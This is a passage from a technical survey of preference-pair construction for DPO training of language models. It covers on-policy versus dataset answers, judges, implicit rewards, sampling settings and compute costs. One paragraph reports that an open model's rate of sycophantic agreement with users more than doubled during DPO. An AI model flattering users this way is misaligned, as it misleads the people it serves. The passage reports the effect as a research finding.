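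*Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (2024) makes a similar comparison prompt by prompt. It scores the model's answer and the dataset's answer with the same judge, then selects the prompts where the dataset's answer scores higher by more than a set margin (0.20 with the reward model PairRM). The method uses these prompts to train a model that improves answers, but the same comparison would also show where the model can still learn from existing answers.

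The judge can also be wrong. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) points out that on harder questions, a model gives fewer correct answers and a reward model is worse at recognizing them. On about 175 of 500 mathematics problems, picking the highest-scoring of 64 samples gave the right answer with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so another 64 samples could easily have given a different result.

For tasks with a right answer, it also matters how often all of the model's answers to a prompt are wrong. An automatic checker can form a preference pair only from a right answer and a wrong one, and such pairs become rare as the success rate falls.

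| Chance that one sample is right | Two samples: one right, one wrong | Eight samples: at least one of each | Eight samples: all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 57% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 18% | 57% | 43% |
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 99% |

Eight failures don't prove that a model can't solve a prompt, since a model with a 31% success rate would fail all eight attempts about 5% of the time. The failures can also be superficial. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports that for models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, post-training reduced the share of tasks they never solved, mainly by teaching basic skills such as well-formed tool calls (commands that let a model use other software). A few supervised examples of the right format might fix such failures more efficiently than preference pairs would.

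A judge that grades general quality will label one answer in any pair as better, even when both are bad. With such a judge, failure on all samples must be defined as no sample reaching some standard, such as the existing answer's score.

If the model will judge its own answers, its skill as a judge needs checking too. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that a model with one billion parameters often made correct solutions wrong when it revised them using its own feedback. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with a perfect judge. But other researchers have seen self-improvement in models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't reliably predict whether a model can improve this way.

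### Two rounds in all four orders

Sun and colleagues used three models that had received different amounts of post-training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, while Zephyr had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, had gone through neither, so they first fine-tuned it for one epoch on the chat data used for Zephyr.

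The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, each model answered the same prompts twice at the start of a round. PairRM, a small reward model that compares two answers directly, labelled both sets. Using one judge removes the difference in labels that confounded Guo and colleagues' comparison of online and offline DPO. Each model went through two one-epoch rounds of DPO, in all four possible sequences of on-policy and off-policy pairs, with $\beta = 0.01$ and the model at the start of each round as the reference. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent.

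| Pairs used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from its own pairs and 3.1 from UltraFeedback's, whereas Zephyr gained 5.6 from its own and 12.7 from UltraFeedback's. Sun and colleagues therefore describe on-policy data as three times as effective as static data for Llama-3 and 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. But after a round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr also gained far more from its own pairs, 12.5 points compared with 3.0 from UltraFeedback's, and reached 33.3%, by far its best result.

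Phi-2's results are harder to interpret because its scores stayed between 4.2% and 6.4%, and a score of 5% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a sampling error of up to about 0.8 points. A round of training on its own answers may have done some harm, but training on UltraFeedback didn't clearly help either.

### The two-stage account

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing alignment into two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and rarely samples answers that the judge would rate highly, so it learns more from diverse answers from other sources. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", the model already gives decent answers and benefits most from high-quality pairs, which it can now produce itself. On this account, Llama-3 began in the second stage, Phi-2 stayed in the first, and Zephyr moved from the first to the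 second during its training round on UltraFeedback.

A third set of training pairs for Zephyr was meant to separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of which model wrote the answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both answers to each prompt, and PairRM again chose between them. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but both answers come from one model, as in an on-policy pair.

| Source of the pairs | Zephyr's gain in the first round | Zephyr's gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
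|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | +5.6 | +12.5 |

GPT-4-turbo preferred a random Llama-3 answer to UltraFeedback's chosen answer in 59% of comparisons, after correcting for length. Yet in the first round, Llama-3's answers helped Zephyr no more than Zephyr's own much weaker answers did. Zephyr evidently needed more than better answers, which fits the claim that a model in the first stage needs more contrast within its pairs.

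The evidence about diversity is less convincing. Sun and colleagues measured diversity by the average difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, which swung widely for UltraFeedback during training but stayed near zero for Llama-3's pairs. Answers of different lengths can produce a large difference without differing much in content. The average can also be near zero because large positive and negative differences cancel out.

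Repetition may also help explain UltraFeedback's weak second round, since Zephyr had already trained on those pairs, while the other two sets were new to it. When the first round used Zephyr's own answers instead, a second round on UltraFeedback raised its score by 8.5 points. Running the experiment with new off-policy pairs in the second round would show how much of the drop comes from repetition.

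In the second round, Zephyr gained about four points more from its own pairs than from Llama-3's. Diversity and quality don't explain this, because the two sets were similarly low in diversity and Llama-3 was still slightly ahead on AlpacaEval (24.6% against 20.8%). So the model's own answers may have had some advantage simply because they were its own.

### Measuring the boundary

To decide which stage a model is in, Sun and colleagues compare its answers with those in the available dataset:

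1. Take a sample of prompts from the dataset. They used 2,000 that they had kept out of training.
2. For each prompt, sample two answers from the current model and take the two answers in the dataset.
3. Let the judge compare each of the model's answers with each of the dataset's, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
4. Calculate the share of comparisons that the model's answers win. Above one half, train on the model's own pairs. Below one half, use the dataset.

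Sun and colleagues report that the check takes 3.2% of one training epoch. The formula beside their scores gives the dataset's share of wins, but the scores and predictions only make sense if the scores are the model's share.

The theory behind the procedure imagines an ideal distribution over answers, $\pi_G$, that matches the judge exactly:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big).$$

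The better source of pairs is then the one whose ranking of answers is closer to that of $\pi_G$. Nobody can compute the probabilities that UltraFeedback's mixture of sources would assign, so Sun and colleagues assume that each source assigns higher probability to its own answers than to the other's. Under that assumption, a source's ranking matches the judge's exactly when the judge prefers that source's answers. The likelihood comparisons described earlier support the assumption for the models, but it remains untested for UltraFeedback. In practice, the procedure measures which source's answers the judge prefers. It doesn't measure diversity, which is supposed to matter most in the first stage.

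A model's stage therefore depends on the dataset and the judge as well as the model itself. The same model could be in the first stage relative to an excellent dataset and in the second relative to a poor one.

| Model | Model's share of wins at the start | After an off-policy round | After an on-policy round | Better source correctly predicted for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 3 of 3 |
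| Zephyr | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 3 of 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 3 of 3 |

The rule picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. With SLiC-HF, a different loss for learning from pairs, it was right in 8 of 9, though one of those was nearly a tie. In the one SLiC-HF miss, Llama-3 had a score of 0.66 in favour of its own answers after a round on UltraFeedback, but training on them cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

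Even the better source can lower a model's win rate. In Pythia's first round, training on UltraFeedback lowered the win rate from 1.8% to 1.3%, and training on Pythia's own answers lowered it to 1.0%, so choosing UltraFeedback counts as a correct prediction. Several other correct predictions also rest on differences of one percentage point or less.

A simpler rule would have done slightly better on the same data. Using a model's own pairs whenever its AlpacaEval score before the round is above 15% gives the right choice in 23 of the 24 cases, including the DPO case that the boundary measurement missed. This cutoff was chosen by looking at the results, so there is no evidence that it works elsewhere. But its accuracy here means that the experiments can't distinguish the boundary score from a general measure of model strength. The boundary score does have the advantage of accounting for the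 available dataset.

The check made its wrong prediction for DPO after Zephyr had trained on its own answers. PairRM then preferred Zephyr's answers in 58% of comparisons, but UltraFeedback's pairs still helped more, adding 8.5 points compared with 5.5 for Zephyr's own. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's answers, which won only 46% of length-controlled comparisons against UltraFeedback's chosen answers, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. They had used the same method for Llama-3's answers, and it is a harder test than the PairRM comparison. Another possibility is that Zephyr had begun to learn PairRM's particular preferences. After training against a judge, it is safer to repeat the measurement with a different judge.

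In *CroCo* (2026), which trains models across languages, the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM gained more from preference pairs built from its own answers than from pairs built from a 3-billion-parameter model's answers. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the answers rather than their quality, but the larger model may have written better ones. In that case, the boundary measurement would also have led to choosing the larger model's pairs.

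### When good answers are unlikely

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that on-policy sampling helps most when the best answers are *unlikely* under the starting model. Their sampling experiments vary how old the model's samples are when it learns from them by changing how many it produces before each refresh, while keeping the size of each update fixed. With more samples per refresh, the later updates use answers from an older version of the model.

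The simplest experiment was a bandit problem, meaning one with a single decision and an immediate reward. Each answer was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, with a known reward. In one version, the highest reward went to tokens that were unlikely under the starting policy, and in the other to tokens that were already likely. Refreshing the samples often led to faster learning in both versions, but old samples did much less harm in the second.

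Tajwar and colleagues then trained language models to produce answers of a particular length, so that they could measure the true reward exactly. For training, they used a reward model learned from preference pairs. When shorter was always better, PPO with fresher samples reached shorter answers sooner. When the target was the average length in the data, 203, fresher samples made almost no difference. They helped most in a third version, where shorter was again better but 95% of the answers in the preference data had been cut short, making the data unlike the starting model's output.

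Fresher samples also helped with general instructions. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did better with them under two other algorithms. Reusing samples for more than one update was less harmful than using old samples. PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, probably because its clipping rule limits the effect of outdated samples.

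They also compared online with offline DPO on the length tasks. When the preference data resembled the starting model's answers, both versions reached an average length of 1.0, but the online version took 0.4 hours and the offline version took 1.3. With the shortened data, online DPO reached a length of zero, while offline DPO stopped at 11.8 on average, with large differences between runs.

### Seeking and covering modes

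Tajwar and colleagues explain these results by the direction of the KL divergence that each method reduces. Let $p$ be the model's distribution and $q$ the ideal one. Supervised training on good answers reduces the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, which is large if $p$ gives very low probability to any answers that are likely under $q$. This objective is "mode-covering" because reducing it means raising the probability of all the good answers. On-policy reinforcement learning reduces the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, which is an average over the model's own answers. This objective is "mode-seeking" because the model can reduce it by concentrating its probability on a few good answers.

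For a softmax with a separate logit for each answer, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the logit of answer $i$ by

$$\text{forward: } \eta\,(q_i-p_i), \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\,p_i\left[\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}+\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\right].$$

The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$ for three answers, where the ideal policy would give B and C equal probability.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
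| Model's probability | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Ideal probability | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Logit change, forward KL | −0.60 | +0.16 | +0.44 |
| Logit change, reverse KL | −0.52 | +0.47 | +0.05 |

Minimizing the reverse divergence quickly moves probability from A to B, a good answer that the model already gives fairly often. Tajwar and colleagues see this fast commitment to a subset of good answers as the main strength of on-policy methods. C is just as good as B, but its probability hardly changes because the size of its update is proportional to its current probability. An on-policy learner therefore needs to already give good answers from time to time.

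They classify DPO as mode-seeking too, even with offline pairs, because most of the probability it removes from rejected answers goes to answers that are already likely. Ren and Sutherland treat much the same shift, which they call the squeezing effect, as a danger. Whether this shift helps depends on whether the likely answers are good. In the bandit and length experiments, on-policy sampling and DPO's downward push on rejected answers worked best together, because fresh samples reveal bad answers that have become likely.

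### Many refreshes against one or two batches

A weak model is, almost by definition, unlikely to produce good answers. So Tajwar and colleagues seem to recommend on-policy sampling in the same situation where Sun and colleagues advise against it. Part of the conflict arises because they make different comparisons. Tajwar and colleagues compare fresh answers from the model with older ones, while Sun and colleagues compare the model's answers with those of other, often stronger models. Both findings can hold, since fresh answers can be better than older ones and still worse than a good dataset.

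The rest may come from how often the model refreshes its samples, though neither group tested this. In the PPO length experiments, the model produced new samples after every one to four updates, so even the runs with the oldest samples were almost online. Sun and colleagues' settings imply nearly 480 updates per round, all on answers the model gave at the start of the round.

A rough calculation shows why frequent sampling could matter for a weak model. Suppose the quality of its answers follows a bell curve, and a good answer is four standard deviations above the average. Only about one sample in 32,000 is that good. The better of two random samples is, on average, 0.56 standard deviations above the model's average. If each round of sampling and training raised the model's average by that amount and left the spread unchanged, good answers would still be only about one in 500 after two rounds,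 but typical after eight. Frequent sampling can therefore reach answers that the starting model would almost never give, provided that the judge can recognize each small improvement.

Tajwar and colleagues recommend sampling from the current model rather than the starting model, because the starting model may miss important answers when the best ones are far from what it usually produces. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a common compromise in which the model trains on a single batch of its own answers, which avoids running a judge throughout training. Neither study offers much support for this compromise when the model is weak.

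The argument fails if there are no small improvements to find. Length is an unusually easy reward to work with because almost any two samples differ in length, and the shorter one is always an improvement. If a checker accepts only complete solutions and every sample fails, refreshing the samples more often produces no pairs. Kim and colleagues' minimum batch size is a similar limit, which in the worst case applies to both online and offline learners. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) shows theoretically that reinforcement learning can overcome poor starting coverage through online exploration, but such exploration involves more than repeatedly sampling from the current model.

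Sun and colleagues' second-round results only partly fit this explanation. Zephyr gained 5.6 points from its first round on its own answers and 5.5 from its second, so it was still improving when the experiment ended. With more rounds, it might have caught up with the run that started with UltraFeedback, which improved much more in two rounds. Phi-2 scored slightly lower after two rounds on its own answers than it had at the start, with no sign of gradual improvement.

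On-policy training can also depend indirectly on off-policy data. In most of their experiments, Tajwar and colleagues scored the new samples with a reward model trained on existing preference pairs, and they note that this requires pairs with broader coverage than the starting model's answers. Someone with a weak model and no such reward model would still need answers from another source.

The starting checks don't stay valid for long, either. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a model inherits its coverage from the base model but may lose it as training changes what it samples. Training can also improve a model, as when one round on UltraFeedback raised Zephyr's share of wins from 0.40 to 0.66. To test the inference about refreshes directly, researchers could train Zephyr and Phi-2 on their own answers, drawing new samples every few updates, and compare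 them with copies that start on UltraFeedback, using the same judge and number of labels.

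## Making preference pairs from the model's own answers

If the starting checks look good, the model can write both answers in each pair. Engineers collect prompts, sample several answers to each, score them, label one as chosen and one as rejected, drop the prompts whose answers don't differ usefully, and train with the DPO loss. Published recipes differ in how they carry out these steps.

| | Li and Khashabi | *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | *Tulu 3* |
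|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | All from the SFT model | Eight from the SFT model, plus a stored one | Four from a pool of models |
| Temperature | 0.7, with top-p 0.9 | 0.6 | Not given |
| Judge | Reward model (27 billion parameters) | The same reward model | GPT-4o |
| Pair | Best and worst sample | Best sample and the stored chosen answer | Top-rated answer and a random lower-rated one |
| Training | One epoch, β = 0.1 | Two epochs, β = 0.1 | One epoch, length-normalized, β = 5 |

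The two values of β are closer than they look because the length-normalized loss divides β by the number of tokens. For a 400-token answer, a β of 5 acts like an ordinary β of 0.0125.

### Prompts and samples

New prompts seem to help more than extra pairs for the same prompts. *Tulu 3* expanded a dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by making more pairs from the four answers that UltraFeedback stores for each prompt. Average performance hardly changed, and scores on three benchmarks fell slightly. Adding pairs with new prompts did help. In a separate test with 100,000 prompts, those that had not been used in supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better than those that had, though the paper's best mix contained both.

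Two settings, temperature and top-p, control how the model samples. The temperature divides every logit before the softmax, so a value below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Top-p then restricts sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If three tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, a temperature of 0.7 changes these to about 0.78, 0.22 and 0.002, and a top-p of 0.9 then removes the third token. A temperature of 2 without top-p raises the third token's probability to about 0.07. If every position in a 400-token answer had these probabilities, the unlikely token would appear about 27 times, and a few such tokens can ruin an answer.

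Li and Khashabi tried to get more varied answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, drawing four samples per prompt. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the samples' average reward from −9.4 to −10.8. The length-controlled win rate after DPO went from 26.9% to 26.2%, a difference small enough to be noise. Asking the model for an answer unlike its previous ones lowered the win rate to 21.4%, below the 24.4% the model scored before DPO. The average reward of these answers was about the same as at temperature 3, so low quality can't fully explain the drop. The model wrote them under an extra instruction, which may have made them untypical of its answers to the plain prompt.

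### Turning scores into pairs

The quality of the chosen answer matters most. In tests on UltraFeedback, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* raised the quality of both answers while keeping the gap between them roughly constant, and win rates rose by 7 to 9 points. Using a worse rejected answer with the same chosen answer added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which pairing the best sample with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. So there is little reason to search for a terrible rejected answer, which the model may also have been unlikely to give.

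The paper's own generation algorithm keeps the stored chosen answer as a safeguard:

1. Select a share of the prompts in an existing preference dataset.
2. Sample eight answers to each from the SFT model, with at most 1,024 tokens per answer.
3. Score them with the reward model and keep the best one.
4. Compare it with the stored chosen answer. The higher-scoring of the two becomes the chosen answer and the other the rejected one.
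5. Discard the stored rejected answer, and combine the new pairs with the untouched part of the dataset.

In the paper's experiments, the chosen answers stayed fixed and the model's samples served only as rejected answers. This can make DPO behave much like supervised fine-tuning. When the rejected answers come from the current model and β is small, the updates from them roughly cancel on average, leaving mainly the updates that make the chosen answers more likely. In a test with rejected answers from the current model, DPO reached a win rate of 37.6% on UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen answers.

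The next step is to drop prompts whose answers show no usable difference in quality. With an automatic checker, these are the prompts where all answers are right or all are wrong. A reward model almost never gives two answers the same score, so filtering by reward requires a minimum gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 means the judge would prefer the higher-scoring answer only 52% of the time. A very strict cutoff isn't necessarily better. When Li and Khashabi kept only part of UltraFeedback, selecting pairs by the total reward of both answers usually worked better than selecting by the gap.

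### The Tulu 3 pipeline

*Tulu 3* drew its prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data, unused parts of the same sources, and other collections. GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model had 271,409 pairs, of which only 7% were in the block labelled on-policy.

The team tested that block with prompts from the fine-tuning data. One dataset contained only other models' answers, a second contained only one-sided pairs, and a third combined the two so that each model contributed the same number of answers. Including the SFT model's answers improved the aggregate score over the dataset without them.

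This is decent evidence for adding one-sided pairs to a large off-policy dataset. It doesn't test pairs in which the model wrote both answers. It also doesn't show that the gain came from using the model being trained, since adding any other model to the pool might have helped. A fair control would add answers from a different model of similar strength.

Later work in this line has not moved towards using the model's own answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the DPO data of OLMo 3, a more recent open model family. The data include 125,000 pairs labelled by a heuristic, 125,000 pairs drawn from the answers of 23 open models and judged by GPT, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs led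 to a lower rate than training only on the heuristic ones, so how pairs are built and labelled can affect behaviour that nobody meant to train.

### Choosing the judge

For mathematics and other tasks with checkable results, an automatic checker is the first choice. It takes little compute and doesn't reward a confident tone. It can also expose the weaknesses of other judges. The *Tulu 3* team generated more than 66,000 pairs for prompts with explicit constraints, then ran a program on the answers chosen by GPT-4o's ratings. Only about 26,000 of them met the constraints. For some prompts, perhaps none of the four answers did. But correct labels on one narrow property evidently don't guarantee better training data overall. The cleaned set raised the score on IFEval, a benchmark for following precise instructions, by only one point and slightly lowered the average over all benchmarks, so the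 team used the unchecked version.

For most open-ended prompts, a reward model or a stronger language model has to judge the answers. The team compared five language models as judges on the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers. The average benchmark score after DPO ranged only from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Samples from one model are usually closer in quality than the answers in UltraFeedback, so the choice of judge could matter more when comparing them.

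*What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that a reward model and a language-model judge ranked answers differently on 10,000 prompts in *Tulu 3*'s version of UltraFeedback. DPO worked better on the data the reward model selected. This is only one comparison of two judges, but it suggests that the reward model, the cheaper option, needn't be worse.

Labeling with the policy itself takes the fewest resources of any option. After a round of DPO, the policy's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, can label the next batch of samples. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues for this method because there is no separate model to train and the reward changes along with the policy.

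If the implicit reward picks the winner, however, the label can only repeat a preference the model already has, not correct it. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on iterative DPO in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, which raised its length-controlled win rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two further rounds on the model's own answers to new prompts raised it to 11.1% when the implicit reward picked the winners, and to 13.9% when a separate reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs picked them.

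In wider tests, the two kinds of reward were about equally accurate on data similar to the training data. On unfamiliar data, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, by about three percentage points on average.

Later work has mostly confirmed this and offers a reason. A separate reward model scores an answer with one layer added on top of the language model's internal representation of the whole text, while the implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the particular tokens. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. Both were always right on the original wordings. The separate model was also always right on paraphrases, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing,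 so training on one wording had taught it the opposite preference on another.

They also tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Similar pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same test answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
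| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The third row is an exception, which Razin and colleagues do not explain. But new samples for the usual mix of prompts are more like the first two rows, and mathematics and code often have a checker. Razin and colleagues also tested the popular explanation that the implicit reward is worse because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. In a graph problem where valid solutions are hard to find but easy to verify, the implicit reward recognized 99% of them, even though the model never produced one.

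*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compared the two on answers generated by Pythia models. Although the separate model started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same pairs as the DPO model, it judged the generated answers more accurately. However, the labels treated as correct came from a larger reward model, which may favour a judge of the same type. Even so, for open-ended prompts the evidence supports training a separate judge or using an existing one.

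### When the samples are too alike

Two samples from one model often share the same style, facts and mistakes. Zhao and Li (2025), in *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)*, argue that such pairs carry a weak signal. Their formal argument is that the average difference in log-probability between the two samples is almost zero. But DPO compares changes from the reference model, so these pairs start training with the same weight as any others.

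Overlap between the answers is a stronger reason for concern. If two 200-token answers share their first 150 tokens, the upward and downward pushes on those tokens' probabilities cancel exactly, and only the last 50 tokens contribute to the gradient. That can be ideal if the answers diverge at the decisive step of a calculation, but it is wasteful if they differ only in phrasing.

Near-ties also leave more room for a judge's quirks. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives the policy that minimizes the DPO loss if the chosen and rejected answers vary independently, with distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

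$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose half of the reference model's answers open with a heading, and the judge's only consistent preference is a slight one for headings, so that 55% of chosen answers and 45% of rejected ones have one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent $1/\beta$ is 10, and 98% of the optimal policy's answers open with a heading. Real training moves toward this optimum but stops well before reaching it.

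Zhao and Li make the samples differ by giving the model a hint. They use LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images and sometimes describes things that aren't there. LLaVA first answers normally. An external model such as GPT-4V compares this answer with a stored good answer and writes a short hint about the main error. LLaVA then answers again with the hint in its instructions. The second answer is used as the chosen one and the first as the rejected one, and the DPO loss uses the prompt without the hint. Two extra loss terms pull the answers LLaVA gives without the hint towards those it gives with the hint, and stop the stored answers from becoming less likely.

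By their measure, the KL divergence between the two answers averaged 0.29 for hinted pairs and 0.17 for ordinary pairs of samples. The next table shows the percentage of answers containing hallucinations on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images.

| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| Stored good answer as the chosen one | 16.1 | 17.7 |
| Own samples, no hint | 14.5 | 15.6 |
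| Own samples, hint from an 8-billion-parameter model | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Own samples, hint from GPT-4V | 10.5 | 11.9 |

Hints clearly helped, and a small critic worked nearly as well as GPT-4V. But ordinary samples had already produced most of the reduction, which seems to contradict the claim that the model learns almost nothing from them. The stored good answers worked worse than the model's own corrected versions, so it may help to have the correction in the model's own words.

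Zhao and Li call the method strictly on-policy. That is a loose use of the term, because the model gave the chosen answer to a prompt that included a hint, and the answer may be quite unlikely without it. The more the hint changes the answer, the less the pair resembles one sampled in the ordinary way. Zhao and Li tested only models that take images, so it is unknown whether hints would help as much for text.

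### When every sample fails

If a model never solves a problem, a checker can't find a correct answer among its attempts to use as the chosen one. DPO also doesn't directly raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves this for the simplified case in which training adjusts each answer separately.

More sampling helps only if the model is close to succeeding. With a 1% success rate, 64 samples include a correct answer only 47% of the time. If the success rate is practically zero, the chosen answer has to come from elsewhere. Engineers can pair a stored correct answer with the model's failed attempt, as in the algorithm with the stored chosen answer. They can also use a hint, if it gets the model to produce a correct answer itself, or leave the prompt out until the model improves.

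Conversely, a model that always succeeds leaves no rejected answer. *Tulu 3* addresses this for prompts with explicit constraints. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint, and an answer to the easier prompt became the rejected answer to the original. The resulting pairs, about 20,000 in total, improved IFEval scores substantially. The same method should work with the model's own answers, since only the prompt has to change to produce a plausible failure.

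### What the pairs cost

If there are 60,000 prompts, with five samples per prompt and 400 tokens per sample, the model would have to generate 60,000 × 5 × 400 = 120 million tokens, and the judge would have to score 300,000 answers. An existing labeled dataset requires no new generation or scoring. Rescoring 60,000 existing pairs with a new judge would take only 120,000 scores.

If one GPU generates 2,500 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model, the sampling takes about 13 GPU-hours. *Tulu 3*'s training run for a model of that size took ten hours on eight GPUs for 271,000 pairs. At that rate, training on 60,000 pairs would take about 18 GPU-hours, so sampling would add roughly 70% to the GPU time, before any scoring.

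Judging the answers can take more compute than sampling them. If a prompt averages 200 tokens, a reward model with 27 billion parameters has to read 180 million tokens, which takes about five times as much arithmetic as generating the answers did. The difference in GPU-hours would be smaller, because reading tokens is much more efficient than generating them one at a time. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) puts the cost of using GPT-4o to judge *Tulu 3*'s data at about $10,000. With four answers to each of 271,000 prompts, that is just under a cent per answer, or about $2,800 for the 300,000 answers here. An automatic checker would cost almost nothing.

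The easiest way to adjust the amount of work is to change the number of samples. The last two columns of the table are based on the assumptions that the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve and that the judge ranks the answers perfectly.

| Samples per prompt | Tokens generated | Answers to score | Best sample above the average (standard deviations) | Gap between best and worst (standard deviations) |
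|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 million | 120,000 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 120 million | 300,000 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 8 | 192 million | 480,000 | 1.42 | 2.85 |
| 16 | 384 million | 960,000 | 1.77 | 3.53 |

Going from two samples to five improves the chosen answer by 0.6 standard deviations and takes 72 million extra tokens, while going from eight to sixteen improves it by about half as much and takes 192 million. A judge whose scores correlate only 0.5 with true quality would halve these gains, so beyond five to eight samples the money may be better spent on the judge or on new prompts. Each refresh of the pairs during training requires generating the samples again.

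A separate judge can also be useful without sampling new answers. Zhang and colleagues, who compared the two kinds of judge on Pythia models, propose a method called DP3O. It trains a preference model on an existing dataset, then replaces the dataset's win-or-lose labels with a blend of those labels and the preference model's estimated probabilities. They report results comparable to iterative DPO with about 42% less training time.

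## Direct tests of own answers against other models' answers

Sampling and scoring a model's own answers takes extra work, so it is only worth doing if those answers work better for training than ones other models have already written. Few experiments isolate this difference, because changing which model wrote the answers usually changes something else too.

### What a fair test holds fixed

Suppose a team trains one copy of a model on its own answers and another copy on an existing dataset, and the copy trained on its own answers scores higher. The team can credit the source of the answers only if it kept these things the same:

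- Prompts. New prompts can raise scores by themselves, as the Tulu 3 team found.
- Number of pairs. A larger set also means more training steps.
- Judge. One judge should label both sets and choose among the same number of answers per prompt, since a larger choice gives a better chosen answer.
- Loss, including β and the reference model.
- Tuning effort. The best learning rate can depend on the data, so each source should get the same number of trial settings.
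- Answer length. Judges tend to favour long answers, and DPO can pick up any difference in length between the chosen and rejected ones.

Whether a comparison needs to control for answer quality depends on its purpose. An engineer choosing between datasets can use whichever works better, even if the only reason is that its answers are better. But an experiment meant to show that a model benefits from answers *because it wrote them* has to separate authorship from quality.

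One way is to swap answers between two models, A and B. Write $G_{AB}$ for the gain that A gets from training on B's answers. If each gain is the sum of a term for the quality of the answers and a bonus $s$ for answers the model wrote itself, then

$$(G_{AA} - G_{AB}) + (G_{BB} - G_{BA}) = 2s,$$

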